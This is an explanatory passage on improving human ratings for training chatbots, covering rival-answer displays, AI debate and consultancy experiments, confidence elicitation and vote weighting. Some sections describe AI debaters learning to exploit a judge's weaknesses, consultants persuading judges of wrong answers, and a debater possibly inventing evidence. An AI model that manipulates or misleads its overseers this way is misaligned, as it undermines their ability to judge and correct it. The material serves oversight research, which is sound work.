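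Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add ratings to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, they give the algorithm the gap between the two answers' ratings as well as the winner. They prove that accurate gaps let it learn from fewer examples, and that it still performs well when the gaps are inaccurate, which matters because human ratings are rarely precise.

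A developer who has only comparisons can still train a model to score answers one at a time. *PaTaRM* (2025) describes a way to do this by checking whether the scores put the answers to each prompt in the right order.

The choice of label format may also matter less than how the chatbot is then trained. Wang and colleagues trained chatbots with three versions of DPO, one that ignored strength of preference and two that used it in different ways. All three scored about 53 on Arena Hard, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers. The researchers then used their best reward model with two other training algorithms, and the resulting chatbots scored 58.6 and 85.0. The higher-scoring chatbot's answers were 19% longer, which may have raised its score, but it also led by 57.6 to 43.8 on a benchmark that corrects for length.

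## Does showing a rival answer make raters more accurate?

Raters can agree, and a reward model can learn their preferences perfectly, even when the raters are all wrong. To test whether seeing a rival answer makes people more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers that the judge can't easily check, such as a point of contract law or a detail in a story the judge hasn't read. The judge then has to rely on what others say, as a rater does when an answer is outside their field.

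### Arguments for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a display much like the one that advocates of changing the task propose. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered and said how likely their answer was to be right. Half then read two arguments written by GPT-4, one for each answer. Everyone went on to question a chatbot, GPT-3.5, freely before answering again.

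The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model's own direct answer was right for exactly three of them, and told participants that it was right most of the time. Some people in each group also knew they would get a £6 bonus if an AI model that imitated their way of questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate. Nobody earned the bonus, and offering it made no significant difference.

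Before any contact with the model, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who had read no arguments were right 69% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. Accepting the model's direct answer every time would have scored 75%. The group without arguments did significantly worse than that, while the group with arguments scored slightly lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

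Reading both arguments made participants shift less towards the model's answer. For someone who began undecided, the average shift would lead to 74% confidence in that answer with the arguments and 83% without them. When the model was wrong, participants who had read the arguments were more accurate than those who had not. The researchers found no matching loss in accuracy when the model was right.

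That last result is encouraging, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. They had planned to test whether the arguments helped people follow the model more selectively, and that test found no significant effect. Someone who trusts the model less will catch more of its mistakes without being any better at telling which answers are mistaken. They should also reject more correct answers, but an experiment with four questions per person could miss a small increase.

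Recchia and colleagues also read the conversations in which people ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong. This happened on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. In 20 of these conversations, the chatbot's replies supported the correct answer after all. In 40, participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by asking in several ways. The rest included slips and lucky guesses. Raters would find fewer contradictions if a model's mistakes were consistent with each other.

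### When less deference pays

Suppose a model is right with probability p. A display raises raters' accuracy by g on the answers the model gets wrong, and lowers it by l on the answers it gets right. The overall change in accuracy is

(1 − p)g − pl

which is positive only if

g > l × p/(1 − p)

The better the model, the more a display must gain on wrong answers to make up for each point it loses on right ones:

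| How often the model is right | Points needed on wrong answers for each point lost on right ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 75% | more than 3 |
| 90% | more than 9 |
| 95% | more than 19 |
| 99% | more than 99 |

In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw arguments was 4 points more accurate overall. Only a quarter of the answers were wrong, so if the arguments made no difference on right answers, they raised accuracy on wrong ones by 16 points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same 16 points would add only 0.8 points overall, and losing one point of accuracy on right answers would cancel that gain.

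The same ratio determines whether a rater is more accurate than someone who accepts every model answer. The share of wrong answers the rater catches must be more than p/(1 − p) times the share of right answers they reject. Across both groups, participants caught about 38% of the model's wrong answers and, judging by their overall score of 71%, rejected about 18% of its right ones. The first share was about twice the second, but it needed to be more than three times as large.

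In an earlier experiment, in 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that people relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy outperforms the model only as long as raters can correctly answer some questions that the model gets wrong.

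The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a developer may want to give some more weight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that approving a wrong answer is the worse mistake in training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. If approving a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the ratio for a model that is right 95% of the time falls from 19 to 1.9. This argument is weaker when raters choose between two answers, because rejecting the right one then rewards the wrong one.

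A developer can also show a rival answer only when two models contradict each other. At least one model must be wrong on those questions, so each is probably less reliable there than on average. Raters who see both answers would then not have to be as accurate to outperform either model.

### Debates about a hidden text

In debate, each side also replies to the other's argument. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that the debater with the true answer would tend to win.

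The first tests with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Human writers had prepared an argument for each of two answers, with supporting extracts from the story. Workers who saw the extracts were more accurate than those who had only the story, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

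In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team then added counter-arguments and gave a smaller group of selected judges five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the extracts answered 74.8% of questions correctly, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments answered 72.2% correctly. The difference was not statistically significant.

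Later experiments had better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used stories from the same collection but did not let the judges read them. The debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, a comparison format in which they questioned a single person who argued for one answer. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the researchers found no difference between the formats.

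*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

The simplest explanation for the improvement since 2022 is that the later debaters gave judges evidence they otherwise lacked. Parrish and colleagues' workers had the extracts whether or not they saw arguments, so the arguments gave them little new evidence. In the later experiments, debaters were the judges' only source of information about the story, and judges could trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a way to verify quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. The later judges also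 had training and more time than the hurried online workers in the earlier study, so access to evidence may not explain the whole improvement.

The hiring experiment by Bohnet and colleagues did not show whether a second option helps by making people think harder or by giving them more evidence. The reading experiments support the second explanation. For the question about the Earth and the Sun, a rival-answer display should therefore include something the rater can check, such as a link to an astronomical almanac, as well as a fluent argument for January.

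### Debates about facts

A person rating a chatbot's answer usually already has some view of the subject, unlike a judge who has never heard of the story. Two recent experiments tested whether debate helps people who start with mistaken beliefs.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about science or technology was true. In one pair, the US government of the 1970s either banned supersonic passenger flights, which is correct, or funded research and then decided they weren't viable. For some participants, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over three rounds, one for each statement, and the participants then answered again. Others questioned a single copy that argued for a statement the researchers had assigned to it.

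In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged the truth of claims about the disease in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

| Human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
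|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In Carro and colleagues' debates, 19 of the 92 participants switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 of the 80 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Participants in the debates changed their minds mainly when they had been wrong, as advocates of showing a rival answer would hope.

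The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. The debate group happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group, and below what guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. It finished only 9 points ahead, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Debate also left many misconceptions in place. Among participants who began with a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, accuracy rose from 20% to only 44%.

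Rahman and colleagues' study compared the formats directly. It is also larger, although each person judged several claims. Final accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy, a statistically significant difference. Most of the difference came from participants with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose from 64% to 71% with debate and fell from 63% to 56% with consultancy. Sceptics improved in both formats, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them was not significant.

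Debates helped AI judges less consistently than human judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These models already knew most of the facts, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did. Developers can't assume that a display tested on AI judges will have the same effect on people.

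### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Debate's advantage depends partly on what researchers compare it with. In the usual form of consultancy, researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed this setup as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater relies on a single expert who may be trying to mislead them. The setup also gives each answer the same chance of being right, as in debate.

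*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy. But that person's model is seldom wrong as often as half the time, and nobody has told it to defend the wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues argue that forcing a consultant to defend the wrong answer can make consultancy artificially weak. They prefer open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it chose.

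Rahman and colleagues' data show how much this matters. They reported results separately for right and wrong consultants, and from their figures one can work out that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a right consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If judges reacted in the same way to a consultant that was right with probability p, their accuracy would be

0.37 + 0.47p

With a consultant that is right half the time, judges would be about 60% accurate, well below the 70% they reached with debate. The two formats would be level if the consultant were right 70% of the time, and consultancy would reach 79% if the consultant were right 90% of the time. Debate would stay at 70% because each side always has an advocate.

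This projection is rough. Judges who knew that a consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. A model might also defend its own mistakes more convincingly than an error someone had assigned to it. But the projection does show that a 10-point lead over an unreliable consultant is weak evidence of how debate would compare with a reliable one.

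Recchia and colleagues' comparison was closer to open consultancy, since the group without arguments questioned a model that was right 75% of the time. That may be why they found no overall gain. In 2025, they knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues' later experiment isn't such a test, because their consultants also argued for assigned statements.

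Supporters of the original baseline can reasonably reply that when a model is nearly always right, a judge who accepts every answer looks excellent, and the test doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong, which is when oversight is needed. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, as Rahman and colleagues did, shows how judges handle the model's errors and also lets readers calculate the overall result for a model of any reliability.

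### How much argument a rater needs

Judges in Khan and colleagues' full debates read up to 900 words per question, which would be expensive for a developer who needs many thousands of labels. Two experiments with AI judges suggest that a shorter display provides much of the benefit.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with single and double consultancy. In double consultancy, the judge sees a case for each answer but no exchange between opponents. This setup is similar to the display Recchia and colleagues tested.

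| Questions | One consultant | A consultant for each answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Seeing both cases accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on easy questions, and a little over half of it on hard ones. If human raters responded similarly, developers could show two short arguments for most questions and keep longer exchanges for difficult ones.

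Elasky and colleagues had one model solve a programming or logic problem and defend its solution. A second model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Debate beat open consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Removing the later rounds of argument did not measurably change the results, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

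In the three successful pairings, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about the same share of right solutions. With a strong model, that is the only kind of change that clearly helps. It may have happened partly because the critic was free to agree, so it didn't have to invent objections to correct answers. A display that always argues for the opposite answer has to show the best case against answer A even when A is right.

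In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking after seeing the criticism, taking it on trust instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers can easily check for both problems with human raters. They can score the critic on questions with known answers and record whether raters test its objections or merely repeat them.

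### Debaters who learn to exploit the judge

The debaters in the experiments with human judges had not been trained to persuade those judges. If developers use debate for training, they will reward a debater whenever the judge picks its side, which gives the debater an incentive to exploit any predictable weakness in the judge.

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the selection helped the side with the correct answer more. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants misled the judges more often. These results are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that having an opponent makes persuasion safer, but choosing among 16 drafts exploits a judge's weaknesses much less than a long training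 run does.

The evidence from training is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. In one, by Wells and others, training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, by Kenton and colleagues, training through debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. So debate may improve on a judge working alone and still be open to manipulation.

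In a theoretical paper that Carro and colleagues also discuss, Voudouris and colleagues show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. For a rating interface, a simpler precaution is to use a model whose training doesn't depend on the raters' verdicts to write the rival arguments. Training then doesn't reward the model for swaying raters, though they could still be swayed by arguments that happen to suit their biases.

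### Workers who argue and revise

The rival argument can come from another person instead of an AI system. In MicroTalk, a crowdsourcing method that Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues introduced in 2016, workers answer a question, justify their answer, and then reconsider it after reading another worker's argument for a different answer. Its successor, Cicero, puts workers who disagree into a live conversation so they can respond to each other's reasoning. In reported tests of both systems, workers became more accurate on tasks such as deciding whether a sentence states that a person lived in a certain place.

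These methods appeal to developers who already collect several labels per answer. If only one of five raters knows that July is midwinter in Australia, a vote will still favour July, but if the raters exchange reasons, that rater can try to persuade the other four. Raters also see a rival argument only where people actually disagree, so they don't spend time on manufactured objections.

But discussion doesn't always help. In another part of Carro and colleagues' experiment, 127 people read an AI debate, answered, and then discussed the question in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after. Six people switched to the right statement and seven to the wrong one. Pooling separate votes without any conversation did as well. The majority vote in groups of three judges was right 62.5% of the time, and slightly more often when confident votes counted for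 more.

One possible reason is that these participants had already read the best arguments for both sides and so had little to tell each other, whereas MicroTalk and Cicero give workers arguments they haven't yet seen. The tasks also differ. A worker who points to the words in a sentence that settle the matter offers evidence that anyone can check, which a layperson discussing the history of supersonic flight usually can't do. Discussion is therefore more likely to help raters check an answer against a document than against specialist knowledge that none of them have.

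### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Raters can also supply the rival answer themselves, by committing to their own answer before they read an explanation. A rater who has written "January" and then reads a confident explanation for July has to face the disagreement, while a rater who reads the explanation first may never think of another month.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways to keep people from quickly accepting an AI system's suggestion: making them wait for it and showing it only on request. Taken together, these designs made people rely less on wrong suggestions than simply showing a suggestion and an explanation did. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

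The oversight experiments can't isolate the effect of answering first, because Recchia, Carro, Rahman and their colleagues all asked for an initial answer in every condition. They do show that answering first offers limited protection against arguments for a wrong answer. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, judges who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one kept their answer only 49% of the time.

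A second study by Recchia and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For every question, participants gave their initial view, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The model was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had a list of research questions the model had written to help them check its work.

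Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, but two others scored close to chance, and the group is too small to show that independent research is better. Still, the result suggests that when raters see the model's answer may matter more than whether they record a first impression. It's easy to abandon a view formed in a few seconds, but someone who has spent 20 minutes finding their own evidence can weigh it against the model's explanation.

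Having raters independently research every answer would cost far too much for routine labelling. A developer could ask for this research on a small sample, and show raters the model's answer only after they have submitted their own answer and a source. A rival-answer display would then suit the cases where the two answers disagree, giving the next rater evidence for each that they can check.

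## What does asking raters for their confidence add?

A rater who commits to an answer before seeing the model's can also say how sure they are. Being asked this may make raters think again and change their judgement. A developer can also use the stated confidence afterwards to decide how much weight to give the judgement.

Confidence is how likely raters think they are to be right, while strength of preference is how much better they think the chosen answer is. Someone who half remembers that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January may be only 55% sure which of two conflicting answers is right, but know that the right one is far better. Someone comparing two correct answers may be 95% sure that the one with tidier headings is better, but think the difference is trivial. On a single scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", both raters might click near the middle, and the developer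 couldn't tell which of them was unsure and which saw little difference.

### Writing down a reason to doubt

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the classic experiments on changing how confident people are in their judgements. People are usually overconfident. In earlier studies the paper cites, answers that people called 90% likely to be right were right about 75% of the time, and answers they called certain were right about 80% of the time. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people who lean towards an answer pay more attention to the evidence for it.

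In one experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that each of their choices was correct. Before choosing answers to ten more questions, they wrote down reasons for and against both options and rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at 90% or more. But the exercise took about three minutes per question, which is too slow for most developers to use for routine labels.

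The second experiment tried a shorter version with 200 people. After 30 ordinary questions, they answered 30 more, and for each of these they chose an answer, wrote down reasons, and then stated their confidence. One group gave the best reason for their choice, another gave the best reason against it, and a third gave one of each. Only the group that wrote only a reason against its choice became significantly better calibrated. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, probably because people already think of one without being asked. In the third group, the reasons against often only qualified the reasons for.

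The benefit was smaller than with the full exercise, and the share of correct answers barely changed. A developer whose training method ignores confidence would gain little from this step, because it mostly improves the raters' confidence ratings.

People also don't always argue against their choice when a text box asks them to. Of the 66 people asked for a reason against their choice, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in its favour. Koriat and colleagues left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the result held when they were included. Later researchers have accepted the basic finding. *Known Unknowns* (2015), for example, lists prompting people to consider the alternative and appointing a devil's advocate among the techniques that reduce overconfidence.

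### Whether the question alone changes anything

Koriat and colleagues asked for confidence in every condition, so they couldn't test the effect of merely asking. But their results on ordinary questions suggest that repeatedly stating a probability doesn't improve calibration. They measured calibration as the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, so lower is better. Over three successive sets of ten questions, the scores were 0.014, 0.017 and 0.014. A score of 0.014 corresponds to a typical gap of about 12 percentage points.

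Feedback can make people's confidence more accurate. In a training programme that Koriat and colleagues describe, people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after each session how closely their confidence had matched their accuracy. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. But the improvement did not carry over to tasks with different content, so a developer might have to repeat the training whenever raters move to a new subject.

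Asking for confidence can also affect how well people do the task. Kit Double and Damian Birney compared people who rated their confidence after each reasoning puzzle with people who only solved the puzzles. In some of their experiments, the ratings tended to help people who trusted their own reasoning and hurt people who doubted it. If raters of AI answers react similarly, asking for confidence could change individual judgements while leaving average accuracy about the same. A developer can check by asking a random half of the raters for their confidence and comparing both halves on questions with known answers.

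### Scoring confidence

To use confidence afterwards, a developer needs to know whether it is any good. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a rater's confidence and what turned out to be true:

(p − o)²

Here p is the rater's confidence in the chosen answer, and o is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A rater who is 90% sure of a wrong answer scores 0.81, and one who is 60% sure scores 0.36. If the answer is right, they score 0.01 and 0.16. A rater who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

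Because the error is squared, raters get the best (lowest) average score by reporting their true confidence. Suppose a rater has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30 and reporting 50% gives 0.25.

Confidence ratings can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose two raters each get 70 of 100 answers right. One says "70%" every time. The other says "90%" for 50 answers and gets 45 of them right, then says "50%" for the rest and gets 25 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second rater's confidence helps a developer decide which labels to check. This advantage, which statisticians call resolution, gives the second rater a lower (better) Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the first.

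### Counting confident votes for more

Carro and colleagues asked people how confident they were, from 0 to 100, before and after they read an AI debate. Judgements made with high confidence after the debate were more often correct. Overall, 61.3% of judgements were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those with confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of judgements met the higher threshold, so a developer who kept just those would discard nearly three-quarters of the labels to raise accuracy by about 14 points.

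The researchers also formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. With weighted voting, the answer with the highest total confidence won. These groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the best result of any method they tried with human judges. But nearly all the improvement came from the debate. With one vote per person, the same groups went from 43.1% to 62.5%, the same 19.4-point gain. Weighting increased the number of correct groups by a net two out of 72, both before and after the debate.

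Simple addition rarely changes the result in a group of three, because one person has to be more confident than the other two combined. If two raters choose July with confidence of 55 each and a third chooses January with 95, July still wins by 110 to 95. For independent raters with well-calibrated confidence, the better weight is the log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p))

This gives a weight of 0.2 to a rater who is 55% sure and 2.9 to one who is 95% sure, so January wins easily. It also gives a lot of weight to anyone who overstates their confidence. A rater who claims to be 99% sure counts as much as about 23 raters who are 55% sure, so developers should measure raters' calibration on questions with known answers before using weights like these.

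Confidence was a less reliable guide for AI judges. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Judges with a true belief were usually more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the pattern reversed for judges with a false belief. The human results pool people who started with true and false beliefs, so they don't rule out a similar problem among people with a firm misconception. For example, a rater convinced that summer comes from Earth being close to the Sun may be most confident when wrong.

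The researchers then put these AI judges in panels of seven and compared ordinary voting with voting weighted by rescaled confidence:

| Belief held by most AI judges on the panel | One vote each | Weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.9% | 81.3% |
| False | 20.7% | 42.9% |

Weighting by confidence let confident minorities overrule majorities, which helped when the majority started with a false belief and hurt when it started with a true one. The gain was larger than the loss, and the experiment had equal numbers of both kinds of panel, so accuracy rose overall. On these figures, weighting would lower accuracy if the majority started with a true belief in more than about 68% of panels.

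### When confidence and accuracy part ways

Recchia and colleagues found that showing people arguments for both answers made their confidence less accurate. Participants who read both arguments had a statistically significantly worse Brier score than those who read neither (0.376 compared with 0.329, where lower is better). Their choices were no less accurate, with 73% correct compared with 69%.

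Those scores look too high for the formula above. To reach 0.376 with 73% of their answers right, participants would have to be certain whenever they were wrong and only about 60% sure whenever they were right. The researchers almost certainly used another common version of the formula, which adds the squared errors for both answers and so doubles the score. Halving the scores gives about 0.188 with the arguments and 0.165 without them.

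On that scale, someone who gave the model's answer a 75% chance every time would score 0.188, because the model was right on three questions out of four. The group that read both arguments did no better than this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the better score of the group without arguments to its confident deference to a model that was usually right, and warn that the result may not hold elsewhere. But deference can't be the whole explanation, because 0.188 is the best score anyone could get by giving the model's answer the same probability every time. The group without arguments must have been at least somewhat more confident in the model when it was right than when it was wrong.

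More evidence can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, online research made people more confident even in the model's wrong answers, including people who earned $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suggest that confidence rose whenever people found support for any of the model's claims. For example, a rater who looks up July temperatures will confirm that they peak in the weeks after early July, as answer A says, but learn nothing about the Earth's distance from the Sun. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the increase still gave some information about which answers were right.

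*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes a similar pattern in a 1965 experiment by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp. People read a case study in four parts. Their confidence grew with each part, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

Average confidence is a poor way to compare interfaces, because the interface that leaves raters more confident can leave them less accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 among people who questioned a single AI consultant, but their accuracy did not improve. People who read a debate ended less confident, at 68, but more accurate.

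### Asking what other people will say

Weighting by confidence may fail if most raters share a mistake and feel sure of it. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a different method, which asks each person to answer and to predict how others will answer. It picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose that 70 of 100 raters say the Earth is closest to the Sun in July, and 30 say January. Those who chose July predict that 16% of people will say January. Those who chose January predict 26%, because they suspect that many people get this wrong. The average prediction is

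0.7 × 16% + 0.3 × 26% = 19%

January actually gets 30%, more than predicted, so the method picks January even though it lost the vote.

To see why this can work, suppose everyone knows that 30% of people would say January if January were correct, but only 5% would if July were correct. Nobody is certain which is correct, so everyone predicts that somewhere between 5% and 30% of people will say January. If January is correct, 30% say it, which is more than the average prediction. By the same reasoning, July would be surprisingly popular if it were correct.

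Adding up raters' confidence would give the wrong answer here. If both months seemed equally likely at the outset, raters who reason perfectly would be about 58% sure if they chose July and 86% sure if they chose January, and July's total confidence would beat January's by about 40 to 26. Weighting votes by the log-odds of each rater's confidence would make January win, but this depends on well-calibrated confidence, which the surprisingly popular method doesn't need because it doesn't use confidence.

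Prelec and colleagues tested their method on questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. On the questions where they also collected confidence, it made about a quarter fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence.

The method needs enough raters per question to compare votes with predictions, whereas many AI answers get only one or two. Some of those raters must know the truth, and raters must have some idea of what others believe. The method also assumes that each question has a correct answer, so it is poorly suited to choosing between two poems. It is better suited to a small set of disputed factual questions than to routine labelling.

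### Graded preferences as training targets

Raters usually report strength of preference by choosing a label such as "slightly better", but developers don't always use this information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama team collected four levels of preference, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest when training Llama 3.

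Liu and colleagues turn each label into a number, z, between 0 and 1. "A is better" becomes 1, "slightly better" might become 0.75, and a tie becomes 0.5. If P is the probability of A winning under the Bradley-Terry formula, the penalty on the reward model is

−z ln P − (1 − z) ln(1 − P)

When z is 1, this is the ordinary penalty. An intermediate value is called a soft target. Suppose the reward model scores A 0.8 points above B, so that P is about 0.69. If the label says that A is slightly better, the penalty is

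0.75 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 1.17 = 0.57

The table shows what happens as the gap between the scores grows:

| Gap between the scores | Penalty for "A is better" | Penalty for "A is slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

With the ordinary label, a wider gap between the scores always reduces the penalty, so training keeps pushing them apart. The soft target's penalty is lowest at a gap of about 1.1, where P is 0.75, and rises if the gap widens further, so a slight preference produces a modest difference in score.

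The researchers trained two small reward models on labels of different precision, then tested them on RewardBench, whose answer pairs came from outside the training collection. These are the shares of pairs they ranked correctly:

| Labels used in training | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Better, tie or worse | 80.2% | 85.8% |
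| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie. Going from three levels to five added less than a point for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. On new pairs from the training collection, five levels beat two by less than half a point.

The experiment used a larger reward model instead of human raters. The model supplied the probability that A was better, and the researchers drew the labels at random so that they matched this probability on average. Real raters are less consistent, and one person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better". When Wang and colleagues used strengths of preference that people had reported, with a different formula, the gain on RewardBench was 1.2 points.

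Liu and colleagues suggest giving the labels a fixed meaning by telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer A. This makes the label a prediction of how others would vote, which is neither confidence nor strength of preference. If 95% of people would choose the answer with tidier headings, the target should be 0.95, even if the headings matter little. An astronomer who knows that January is right but expects only 30% of people to choose it should give January a target of 0.3, and training would then favour July.

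For factual questions, a developer could instead set the target using the astronomer's own confidence that January is right. The target's accuracy would then depend on how well calibrated the rater is. If raters say 90% when they are right 75% of the time, as in the studies that Koriat and colleagues cite, the target score gap will be 2.2 instead of 1.1. A developer who has tested the raters on questions with known answers can correct this by entering 75% wherever they say 90%.
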